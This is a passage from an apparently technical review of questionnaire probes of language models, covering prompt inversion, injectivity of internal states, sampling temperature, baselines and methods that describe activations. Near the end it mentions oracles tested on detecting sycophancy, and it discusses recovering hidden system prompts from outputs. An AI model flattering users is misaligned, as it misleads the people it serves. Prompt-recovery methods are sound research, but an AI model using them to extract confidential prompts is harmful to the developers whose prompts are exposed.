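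The results also conflict on whether chat training makes a prompt easier to recover. Zhang and colleagues recovered more from the base model, while Suhail and colleagues recovered more from the chat model. The two teams used different models, inverters and numbers of responses, so we can't tell from their results how much a base model such as GPT-2 would reveal about its prompt.

A longer output reveals more about the prompt. Nazir and colleagues trained inverters to reconstruct prompts from the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the sampled text. For the chat version of Llama 2, the inverters recovered 24 per cent of prompts exactly from the probabilities for one token and 51 per cent from those for 64 successive tokens. This also matters for questionnaire probes that calculate an average rating from the model's probabilities for each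 digit instead of sampling a rating, since those probabilities depend on the prompt too.

A response can depend on its prompt even when no reader would notice. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used datasets of responses from models whose system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, stated a preference for some animal. The requests were unrelated to the animal. The paper's method searches for the system prompt that would make a whole dataset most probable, and it reliably found prompts that named the right animal. This took thousands of responses, so a single response may carry only a faint trace of its prompt. Still, checking that a response does not mention the questionnaire item's subject is not enough to establish that the response is independent of the item.

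### Different prompts give different internal states

An inversion experiment can fail simply because the inverter is poor. For the model's internal state, there is a mathematical result that does not depend on the quality of any inverter. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states. Write **r**(*s*; *θ*) for the model's final activations at the last token of prompt *s*, given weights *θ*. The model uses these activations to choose the first token of its response. The theorem covers standard transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, that start from random weights and train for any finite number of steps. With probability 1,

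*s* ≠ *s*′ implies **r**(*s*; *θ*) ≠ **r**(*s*′; *θ*)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective.

The proof starts with two different prompts and the squared distance between their states,

*d*(*θ*) = |**r**(*s*; *θ*) − **r**(*s*′; *θ*)|².

The operations in these networks are smooth enough that *d* is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near any point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, its zeros form a set with no volume. For example, *x*² − *y*² is zero only along two lines in the plane, and a randomly chosen point has zero probability of being on either line.

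Nikolaou and colleagues show that *d* is not zero everywhere by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different states. If the prompts differ in their last token, they switch off everything except that token's embedding and its position. If the prompts differ earlier, they make one part of the attention mechanism attend almost entirely to the first difference. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the probability that any two of them share a state is also zero.

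Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of two prompts colliding stays at zero during training. A step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume.

They also looked for collisions in real models by running 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web pages and computer code through six models and comparing about 5 billion pairs of states. No two states were the same. In a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no collisions. Some states were close, though. The smallest distance in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

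The theorem has exceptions. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, prompts that differ only in those tokens will collide. Rounding can also merge states. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights, rather than the activations, to 4 bits. Von Strauss also notes that the proof does not cover training in low precision or with hard limits on the size of updates. Developers commonly use both, so for many real models the collision tests are better evidence than the theorem.

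In practice, algorithms can also recover the prompt from the internal state. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm uses the activations at every position in the prompt. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the recorded activations, keeps that token and moves to the next position. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, confirm that GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions. Their own method searches among continuous embeddings before choosing a token. The share of ten-token prompts it recovered exactly rose from 67 to 97.5 per cent as they allowed it more steps and candidates.

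A short extension of the proof in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* shows that two different prompts almost surely give different probabilities for the next token. If a program samples from those full probabilities, I(*P*; *R*) is therefore greater than zero for any questionnaire with more than one item. The theorem doesn't give a minimum size for the difference in probabilities, which could be far too small to matter.

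### Why "prompt or state" is not a clean choice

Someone defending a questionnaire probe might say that the response reflects the model's state, and a critic might reply that it reflects the prompt. In an ordinary run, both are right. Write *A* for the model's complete activations at the end of the prompt. The prompt determines *A*, and by the theorem *A* determines the prompt, so anyone who knows one could in principle work out the other. It follows that

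I(*A*; *R*) = I(*P*; *R*).

The statistical link between the responses and the model's complete internal state is exactly as strong as the link between the responses and the prompt, however many responses a researcher collects. Deleting the prompt from the saved text changes neither link.

Claims about a model's restlessness concern only one aspect of *A*, defined earlier as *S*. Many prompts could give the same value of *S*. For example, "I feel restless when nothing is happening" and "My legs will not keep still" might activate a representation of restlessness equally strongly, even though the rest of the activations differed. The question is again which activations influenced the response.

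The theorem doesn't answer this, because activations can contain information that the model never uses. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) treats as an open question how the recoverable information about a prompt relates to the directions in activation space that the model uses for prediction. Every word of an item survives in the activations, but that isn't evidence that every word shaped the response.

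The match between prompts and states also holds only while nobody interferes with the model. In steering, an experimenter adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) uses the injectivity theorem to argue that almost surely no prompt could produce the resulting states. An experimenter can therefore separate the state from the prompt, but only by intervening in the model.

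### How much this says about questionnaires

None of these inversion studies tested questionnaire items. Their prompts were mostly instructions and questions, and the inverters usually trained on prompts from the same collections as the test prompts. Performance fell sharply on prompts from other collections. Zhang and colleagues' inverter recovered almost no prompts exactly from two such collections, and Ye and colleagues' inverter recovered only about 1 per cent exactly from several models when the prompts came from an unfamiliar source. Part of an inverter's success must come from learning what prompts in its collection usually look like, which allows it to fill in wording that cannot be inferred from the response.

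For a questionnaire, a researcher could run a simpler test. In the altered-states experiment, which used 63 items, a rater could receive the list of items and the shuffled responses and try to match them. Guessing would be right about once in 63 attempts. If the rater were right 90 per cent of the time, the mutual information would be at least 4.9 bits out of a possible 6.0, by Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information. I expect a good rater would do far better than chance, although the pairs of opposite statements about meditation might be hard to tell apart.

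A failure to recover the item would prove much less, especially for ratings. As Ye and colleagues point out, "3-1" and "1+1" can both produce the answer "2", and no method can recover the expression from that answer alone. A rating on a five-point scale carries at most 2.3 bits, so it cannot identify one item among 63, even if the item's wording completely determined the rating.

Even when the prompt can be recovered from a response, the response can still be evidence about the model. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Llama 2 was asked which of three energy sources is nonrenewable. It answered "coal", with an explanation, in all three of the responses they print. The question is easy to guess from these responses, but they are also decent evidence that the model knows the answer. Similarly, one model might continue the restlessness item with "so I go out and walk for hours" and another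 with "but that almost never happens to me". Both make the item easy to guess, but if the difference persisted over many samples and rewordings, it would have to come from the models, since they received the same prompt.

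## Sampling at high temperature

Skipper and colleagues ran GPT-2 at a temperature of 2 to make its responses more varied, possibly reflecting how people's experiences of the same altered state vary. Unlike deleting the prompt, raising the temperature changes what the model writes. But varied responses can still depend on the prompt, and the formula for temperature shows how much of that dependence remains.

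### How temperature changes the probabilities

Before each token, a language model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the standard formula, called softmax, that turns these scores into probabilities at temperature *T*:

P(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ / *T*) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ / *T*).

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 gives the model's own probabilities. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between scores, which moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. For any two tokens *u* and *v*,

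P(*u*) / P(*v*) = exp((*z*ᵤ − *z*ᵥ) / *T*).

If a prompt gives "fear" a higher score than "one", "fear" remains more likely than "one" at every finite temperature. The prompt stops affecting the probabilities only in the limit as *T* goes to infinity, where all tokens become equally likely.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and can receive one of two prompts, "anxiety" or "unity".

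| | fear | the | one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores after "anxiety" | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Scores after "unity" | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probabilities after "anxiety", temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Probabilities after "anxiety", temperature 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The probabilities after "unity" are the same in reverse order. If both prompts are equally common, a single token carries 0.77 bits of information about the prompt at temperature 1 and 0.36 bits at temperature 2.

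Raising the temperature has removed more than half of the information in each token, but a response contains many tokens. At temperature 2, each "fear" adds 2 to the natural logarithm of the odds that the prompt was "anxiety", each "one" subtracts 2, and "the" changes nothing. After the "anxiety" prompt, the average gain per token is 2 × (0.665 − 0.090) = 1.15, so ten independent tokens give expected log odds of 11.5 for the right prompt, which is odds of about 100,000 to 1. About 1 per cent of the time, however, the ten tokens would be evenly balanced or favour the wrong prompt.

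This calculation assumes that the draws are independent and the scores stay fixed. A real model computes new scores after every token, so one strange token can pull the rest of the text off topic. Real vocabularies are also far larger. Suppose we add 50,000 other tokens, roughly as many as GPT-2 has, each with a score of −10 after either prompt. Together they receive 3.5 per cent of the probability at temperature 1 and 97 per cent at temperature 2. At temperature 2, even 75 tokens, the length of a response in the altered-states experiment, would give expected log odds of only 2.8, or about 16 to 1. High temperature can therefore remove most of the prompt's signal, because most of the sampled tokens carry almost no information about the prompt.

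The noise from a high temperature also obscures any signal from the model's internal state, because temperature divides every score by the same number, whatever produced it. Suppose the wording of an item adds 4 points to the score of "fear", and a representation of the model's own anxiety adds 1. At temperature 2 these contributions become 2 and 0.5. The wording still contributes four times as much as the state, so raising the temperature doesn't make the state's influence easier to separate from the prompt's.

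### Why varied samples can reveal more about the prompt

Research on prompt inversion directly tests this safeguard. In the experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed each prompt from 64 responses sampled at a temperature of 1.5. When they lowered the temperature to 1, the reconstructions got worse. The average cosine similarity to the true prompt fell from 96.7 to 94.7 (out of 100), and a measure of overlapping word sequences fell from 56.9 to 45.0. Unfamiliar input might explain part of the drop if the inverter had trained only on responses sampled at 1.5. Even so, the higher temperature clearly did not hide the prompts.

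Zhang and colleagues chose a temperature high enough that the model's responses varied, and they conjecture that this variation helps to identify the prompt. Sixty-four identical responses would contain no more information than one. When the responses vary, they also show which other continuations were likely, and those depend on the prompt.

In a variation on the three-token example, two prompts favour the same token. The scores for "I", "fear" and "one" are 6, 2 and 0 after one prompt, and 6, 0 and 2 after the other. Drawing "I" does not help distinguish the prompts, because it is equally likely after both. The model draws "I" 98 per cent of the time at temperature 1 but only 84 per cent of the time at temperature 2, so "fear" and "one", which do help distinguish the prompts, appear more often at the higher temperature. With 64 independent draws, the expected log odds for the right prompt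 are 2.0 at temperature 1 (about 7 to 1) and 4.6 at temperature 2 (about 100 to 1). Raising the temperature can therefore increase or reduce the information about the prompt, depending on the scores.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no improvement when they increased the number of responses from 64 to 256. Recovery would presumably get worse again at a temperature high enough to turn every response into noise.

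Exact next-token probabilities lose no information when the temperature rises. Anyone who knows the temperature can take their logarithms, multiply by *T* and recover the original scores, apart from a constant that makes no difference. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) appears to show the opposite. Its inverter, which reconstructs a prompt from these probabilities, worked best at temperature 1 and worse at higher settings. The drop therefore has more to do with the inverter, or with rounding, than with what the probabilities contain.

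According to Morris and colleagues, the only foolproof way for a company to keep its prompts secret is to hide the probabilities and set the temperature to 0, so that repeated queries return the same text. "Foolproof" is too strong, since even one response can reveal its prompt's subject. Their advice is the opposite of the safeguard used in the altered-states experiment.

Averaging restores the prompt's signal for a similar reason. Suppose the embedding of a response is the sum of a part that the prompt fixes and a part that varies randomly from sample to sample. Averaging *n* independent responses leaves the first part unchanged and shrinks the random part by a factor of √*n*, so a hundred responses reduce the noise to a tenth. Averaging over different items on one topic also dilutes each item's particular wording and keeps the topic they share. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines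 Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging shrinks variation from repeated runs and from items, but not the effect of a fixed choice, such as the model or the temperature. The subject of the anxiety items is also fixed, so averaging does not remove its effect. Skipper and colleagues averaged their scores over the three items in each factor, which partly restored whatever the high temperature had blurred.

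### What happens to the text

High temperature has a bad reputation among people who generate text. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) cites an analysis of GPT-2 that found repetitive text at low temperatures and incoherent text at high ones.

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive recent measurements, testing 29 newer models in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*. In one experiment, ten models wrote long stories, and another model scored their quality from 1 to 10. Under plain sampling at temperature 2, the stories were "word salad" from the first paragraph, and their opening passages scored between 1 and 2. At temperature 1, with various rules for excluding unlikely tokens, the openings scored about 5. They also tested coding agents, in which a model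 edits software to fix reported faults. With plain sampling at temperature 2, an agent using Qwen3.5-9B fixed none of 100 faults.

Roush and colleagues traced the collapse to the large number of unlikely tokens in the vocabulary. A common rule called top-p keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover a set share of the probability, here 90 per cent. At one point in a story by Llama 3.1 8B, reaching 90 per cent took 4 tokens at temperature 1 and 51,845 at temperature 2. A stricter rule, which keeps only tokens with scores close to the highest, prevented the collapse. With this rule, the same coding agent fixed 51 of the 100 faults at temperature 2, and the story openings were almost as good as at temperature 1.

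We can't judge how coherent a response was from temperature alone. Skipper and colleagues give a temperature of 2 but mention no rule for excluding unlikely tokens. Unless they used a strict one, much of what GPT-2 wrote was probably close to nonsense.

Problems can start at temperatures well below 2. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B respond to 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. They told two AI judges to penalise incoherence. One judge ranked the response at 1.5 last for 499 prompts, and the other did so for all 500. Parupudi and colleagues calculate that at 1.5, about 13 percentage points of probability shift away from the tokens that the model had rated plausible. The true figure must be much larger, because their calculation covers little more than the 200 highest-scoring tokens at each step, and 88 per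 cent of the tokens drawn at 1.5 were outside those 200.

High temperatures degrade some models' output more than others'. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), six of thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at about 1.6, some responses started coherently and then drifted into odd symbols and fragments of other languages. This usually happened in fewer than 5 per cent of responses from OpenAI's models, but the researchers still capped the temperature at 1.8. A response of 75 tokens might end before it had drifted very far.

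Very low temperatures also cause problems. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that models answering questions about long documents fell into endless loops more often at temperature 0 than at 1. The loss of coherence that matters for questionnaire probes mostly occurs above 1.

Incoherent text may well be less circular because it depends less on the item, but it also depends less on the model. If a program drew every token in the vocabulary with equal probability, GPT-2 and any other model with the same vocabulary would produce the same kind of text, whatever their weights or internal states.

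### Variability and independence

Greater variability among the responses to one prompt is not evidence that they depend less on the prompt. In the first three-token example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the uncertainty about the next token, for someone who knew the prompt, from 0.64 to 1.20 bits, and reduced the information about the prompt. In the second example, both the uncertainty and the information increased.

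Repeated ratings can vary very little and still follow the prompt closely. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had models answer a workplace questionnaire as real employees whose profiles were included in the prompt. For the item "I don't like changes", 20 answers for the same profile had an average standard deviation of 0.21 on a five-point scale. Almost all the variation came from differences between the profiles.

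Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that temperature made little difference to their results. They tried six settings from 0 to 1.5 on five models, but two of the models ran at a fixed temperature throughout and so showed how much the results varied by chance. Of the other three, two varied no more than this and the third varied slightly more, with no steady trend. They add that users can no longer set the temperature on several leading models, so this safeguard isn't available for them.

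*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a study of emotion ratings, raised each model's temperature to the highest value that still gave coherent output. Most models' ratings became no more diverse. Qwen 3's ratings became more diverse but also moved further from human ratings. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), the correlations between questionnaires moved further from those in human data as the temperature rose above each model's default.

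However, the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes experiments in which some models' personality scores did change with temperature. This need not mean that the models' personalities changed, because temperature alone can shift an average rating. At temperature 1, the model from the earlier example answers "4" with a probability of 0.7 and "2" with a probability of 0.3, so its average rating is 3.4. At temperature 2, its average is 3.2. As the temperature rises, any model's average on a five-point scale eventually approaches 3, because all five answers become equally likely.

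Sampling many responses is still worthwhile because it lets researchers estimate the spread. At temperature 1, the same model's responses have a standard deviation of 0.92, and a researcher who asks only once has a 30 per cent chance of recording "2". With 100 samples, the standard error of the average falls to 0.09, so the average is a good estimate of how this model responds to this item, whatever the reason for the response.

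Free-text answers to the same prompt can vary widely. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 samples of each. Differences between prompts explained 36 per cent of the variance in how original the ideas were, and random variation between samples explained 11 per cent. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4 per cent and random variation explained 34 per cent. A researcher who took one sample per prompt could easily have mistaken a chance difference in the number of ideas for an effect of the prompt.

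*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates sampling noise on survey questions from 10 runs of the same prompt, and separately estimates the effect of wording from 30 versions of the prompt at temperature 0. The altered-states experiment can't separate the two because it has only one response per item.

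## Comparing with random tokens and with better baselines

As another safeguard, Skipper and colleagues compared GPT-2's unaltered responses with a baseline of tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. This tests the null hypothesis that the responses and the random tokens resemble the questionnaire item equally. If the responses score higher, the researcher can reject that hypothesis, but the result doesn't favour any one of the explanations that predict a higher score over the others.

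Circularity is one of those explanations. The sentence about the silent house will resemble "I feel restless when nothing is happening" more than a random string such as "marble Tuesday export under" does. The most circular response possible, an exact copy of the item, would score even higher, with a cosine similarity of 1.

Random tokens are still useful for checking the measurement. Some embedding models assign fairly high similarity to almost any two texts, so a score of 0.6 means little without the score for random tokens. If the responses scored no higher than random tokens, there would be no resemblance to explain.

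### Stronger comparisons

One baseline is text that the same model writes without the questionnaire item in its prompt. Comparing this text with the model's responses to the item shows how much the item changed what the model writes.

A researcher can also pair each response with the wrong item. Let *S*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between item *i* and the response to item *j*. The average of *S*ᵢᵢ minus the average of *S*ᵢⱼ for different items measures how much more closely responses match their own items than other items. To test this difference, the researcher randomly reassigns responses to items many times and counts how often the average similarity is at least as high as with the true pairs. In the altered-states experiment, factors such as anxiety and unity had three items each. Three items allow only six assignments, so a test within one of these factors could never give a p-value below 1/6.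 The full set of 63 items would allow a much more sensitive test. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, shuffling their labels among positions in a text to check that their method then performed at chance. But in a questionnaire probe, a larger difference means that the responses depend more on their items, so the most circular responses pass this test most easily.

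A baseline with the same length and vocabulary as the response shows whether a score depends on anything besides word choice. The simplest such baseline is the response itself with its words shuffled. An embedding that only counts words scores the shuffled and original versions the same. If a modern embedding also scores them nearly the same, it is mostly measuring vocabulary.

Irrelevant questions are especially useful for ratings. If a model answers "4" to the restlessness item and also to "I own a bicycle" and "I was born in March", its "4" for restlessness probably reflects a habit of answering "4". For free text, answers to irrelevant questions show how much of the score comes from the model's usual way of answering any question.

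Finally, the researcher can use the same prompt in two sets of runs and alter the model's internal state in only one. This comparison needs its own controls, such as sham runs and matched random directions, because almost any disturbance might change the text.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Prediction if only the prompt matters | Prediction if the prompt and the state matter |
|---|---|---|---|
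| Random tokens | Any resemblance to the item | Response scores higher | Response scores higher |
| Text written with no prompt | Effect of giving the model an item | Response scores higher | Response scores higher |
| Response to another item | Match to this particular item | Response scores higher | Response scores higher |
| Same words, shuffled | Word order and grammar | Response scores the same or higher | Response scores the same or higher |
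| Answer to an irrelevant question | Effect of the question's subject | Response scores higher | Response scores higher |
| Same prompt, state unaltered | Effect of the state | No difference | Difference |

The two hypotheses predict different results only in the last comparison, because it is the only one in which the model's internal state varies while the prompt stays fixed.

The other comparisons can still show what a score consists of. Suppose random tokens have an average similarity of 0.05 to the items, unprompted text 0.20, responses to other items 0.40, shuffled responses 0.55 and intact responses 0.60. (These numbers are invented.) The gap of 0.55 between responses and random tokens then has four parts:

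- 0.15 for being this model's ordinary prose
- 0.20 for being about the sort of thing questionnaires ask about
- 0.15 for vocabulary that suits the particular item
- 0.05 for word order

The trained weights and the prompt could account for all four scores. An internal state might have contributed to some of them, but subtracting the scores from one another can't show whether it did.

### What a model writes without a topic

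Random tokens would be a natural zero point if a model without a meaningful prompt chose its tokens at random. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, tested whether models come close to this. The measure was entropic deviation,

ED = 1 − *H* / log *V*,

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token and *V* is the size of its vocabulary. It is 0 when every token is equally likely and 1 when one token is certain. With a vocabulary of eight tokens, a model that divides its probability evenly between two of them has an entropy of 1 bit out of a possible 3, so its deviation is 0.67.

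Hryszko collected 31,200 generations, most of them about 500 tokens long, from six transformers and Mamba2, which has a different architecture. Some prompts were meaningful text from encyclopedias, news, fiction or computer code, and others were empty or nearly empty. The three largest transformers had the following average deviations after the empty or nearly empty prompts.

| Prompt | Average entropic deviation |
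|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.268 |
| Nonsense syllables | 0.286 |
| An instruction to be random | 0.308 |
| A stub such as "The" | 0.312 |
| Empty string | 0.314 |

These transformers averaged 0.297 after the near-empty prompts and 0.338 after the meaningful ones. Each transformer's figure after near-empty prompts was between 86.8 and 89.0 per cent of its figure after meaningful ones, and for Mamba2 it was 92.6 per cent. Hryszko concludes that most of the non-randomness is intrinsic to the trained weights.

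Entropic deviation measures how concentrated the probabilities are, regardless of which tokens are most likely, so this result doesn't mean that a prompt determines only about a tenth of what a model writes. In the earlier three-token example, the model favoured "fear" after one prompt and "one" after the other, but the deviation was 0.60 both times. After near-empty prompts, the model also had the tokens it had already written as context. Even an "empty" prompt contains a marker for the start of the text, as Hryszko points out.

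The transformer figures look doubtful. The standard deviation of the deviation within each generation averaged 0.44. A quantity between 0 and 1 that averages 0.34 can't have a standard deviation above √(0.34 × 0.66) = 0.47. To be so close to this limit, the deviation must have been near 0 or 1 at most positions, and near 0 at roughly two-thirds of them. That would mean a working language model often gave almost every token in its vocabulary about the same probability, even while continuing a news article. A recording fault seems more plausible, for instance if missing scores were counted as equal scores. Such a fault would make the models look more random than they are, so Hryszko's main conclusion probably still holds, but the percentages may be wrong.

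Other evidence shows which subjects models tend to write about when the prompt doesn't supply one. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026), 16 models continued 36 short openings with no set topic, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark. Another model labelled the subjects of the 256,000 samples. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1 per cent of the time and mathematics 24.6 per cent of the time. Meta's Llama models tended towards literature (9.1 per cent), psychology (7.6) and philosophy (6.7). The DeepSeek models wrote about religion 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.05 per cent for GPT-OSS.

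These habits could distort a questionnaire probe. Llama's unprompted text would probably resemble an anxiety item more than GPT-OSS's would, because more of it is about psychology. Both would score higher than random tokens, and a researcher using only that baseline might mistake the difference between the models for a difference in anxiety. Subtracting the score of each model's unprompted text would correct for this. The default topics are also a disposition, though, and they reveal something about each model without a questionnaire.

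Researchers can leave out the prompt in more than one way. Kwon and Zou omitted the formatting that normally marks a user's turn in a chat. When they included it, the models often briefly asked what the user wanted, which would be a very different baseline. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026), a paper on text generation, compared six ways of estimating a model's token scores without context. None was best on every task. The prompt "Answer:" improved results in mathematics but made encyclopedia-style text worse. Researchers should therefore try several versions of "no prompt" and report whether the result changes.

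Unprompted text also reflects the training data. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compared text that models wrote from an empty string or a neutral instruction with text they wrote to continue 1,000-token passages. The unprompted text was more similar to the training data, probably because a passage narrows the range of topics.

### Partial-input baselines

Another kind of baseline removes the part of the input that is supposed to matter and checks whether performance falls. This method became well known through research on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Nobody should be able to do this reliably without seeing the premise.

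*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier chose the right label 67 per cent of the time on the SNLI dataset, and between 52 and 54 per cent on two test sets from another dataset. Always choosing the most common label in SNLI would be right 34 per cent of the time, according to *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020). The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one writer produced the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and "not" is a good clue that the label is "contradiction".

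Text written by language models contains similar clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on human-written hypotheses from SNLI scored 72 per cent on other SNLI hypotheses and 88 per cent on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

The altered-states experiment could have used a partial-input baseline by leaving out GPT-2. The researchers would give the altered encoder a copy of each questionnaire item in place of GPT-2's response, then score it in the usual way. If the contrast between anxiety and unity still appeared, the items and the encoder would be enough to produce it.

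A low partial-input score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of clues, because some clues only work in combination. When *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) added a single word from the premise to each hypothesis, accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 per cent. A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model can succeed without the premise, but not that models given the premise ignore it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the premises so that hypothesis-only models would fail. Models that saw the full input still got most of these cases right, so they were using the premise.

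Similarly, a questionnaire item that predicts the response on its own doesn't rule out an effect of the internal state.

### Describing activations without seeing them

Partial-input baselines have become important in research on describing a model's internal state in words. In this research, a second model, the describer, receives a target model's activations and answers a question about them. A correct answer could come from something the target model added while processing its input, or from the input itself, which the activations largely preserve.

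Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving the describer the original input text but no activations. They call information privileged if it is available from the model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested two methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts the activations for one token into the describer's own processing, and needs no training when the describer is the same model as the one it describes. LIT trains the describer to answer questions from the activations for every token at one layer.

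The tasks came from earlier research on such methods. In one, the target model read "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and the describer had to name the country's official currency. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and describer, the accuracies were as follows.

| Task | LIT | Patchscopes | Input text only |
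|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

With Ministral 8B, the input-only describer averaged 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. With Llama, LIT did significantly better than the input-only model on the two questions about athletes, but its access to activations may not explain all of the difference. LIT's training also taught it to answer briefly, while the input-only model sometimes ran past the 20-token limit.

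To check whether the activations preserved the input well enough to explain LIT's scores, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at one layer. They then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama, which scored 0.82 on currencies and 0.68 on companies. Llama matched or beat LIT on four of the six tasks but scored lower on both questions about athletes.

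A harder test used facts that only the target model had learned. The researchers invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other favourites, and trained the target model on biographies of them. They then gave the target model the text "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the describer had to supply the facts about that person.

In the first version, the facts fitted the names, so a describer could guess a country from a name such as Mohammad Aziz. Activations seemed to help a great deal in this version. LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the input-only describer, and both methods also did much better than it on music and board games.

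When a target model was trained on the same people with their facts shuffled, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3 per cent, but its answers matched the original countries 94 per cent of the time. The answers reflected the country each person's name suggested instead of the one the target model had learned.

Patchscopes still scored 24 per cent on sports and 27 per cent on board games with the shuffled facts, but it had an unfair advantage because it produced one answer for each layer of the describer and got credit if any was right. A fair baseline needs the same number of attempts. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary model that many attempts but no activations, it scored 19 per cent on both.

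In a third version, both the names and the facts were fantasy, such as a country called Lumina. Both methods scored zero on all six questions, although the target model could usually recall the facts when prompted directly. This failure is harder to interpret because a model that has processed only a person's name may not yet have retrieved that person's favourite food, so the activations may have contained little to describe. In a later test with at most ten possible answers per question, a probe trained on these activations was right between 18 and 38 per cent of the time. If the ten answers were equally common, guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the activations probably contained some information about the answers.

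The reverse test is more convincing. Li and colleagues trained the describer on the fantasy facts and used a target model that had no exposure to them. LIT still gave the "correct" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question, so much of this must have come from the describer's own knowledge.

### When activations add something

Activation oracles, another family of describers, have a similar problem. Their training includes predicting the tokens near a given activation, so they can answer by paraphrasing the text they recover. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this "text inversion". On three tasks where text inversion could not help, the oracles performed at or near chance. In one, they had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written any of it, and they produced the same few numbers whatever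 the problem.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that the scoring hid some of the oracles' ability. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle was right only 50 per cent of the time because it almost always answered "No". But in random pairs of one sycophantic and one ordinary case, it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic case 83 per cent of the time. Scoring only the yes-or-no answers can therefore make a method look no better than its baseline.

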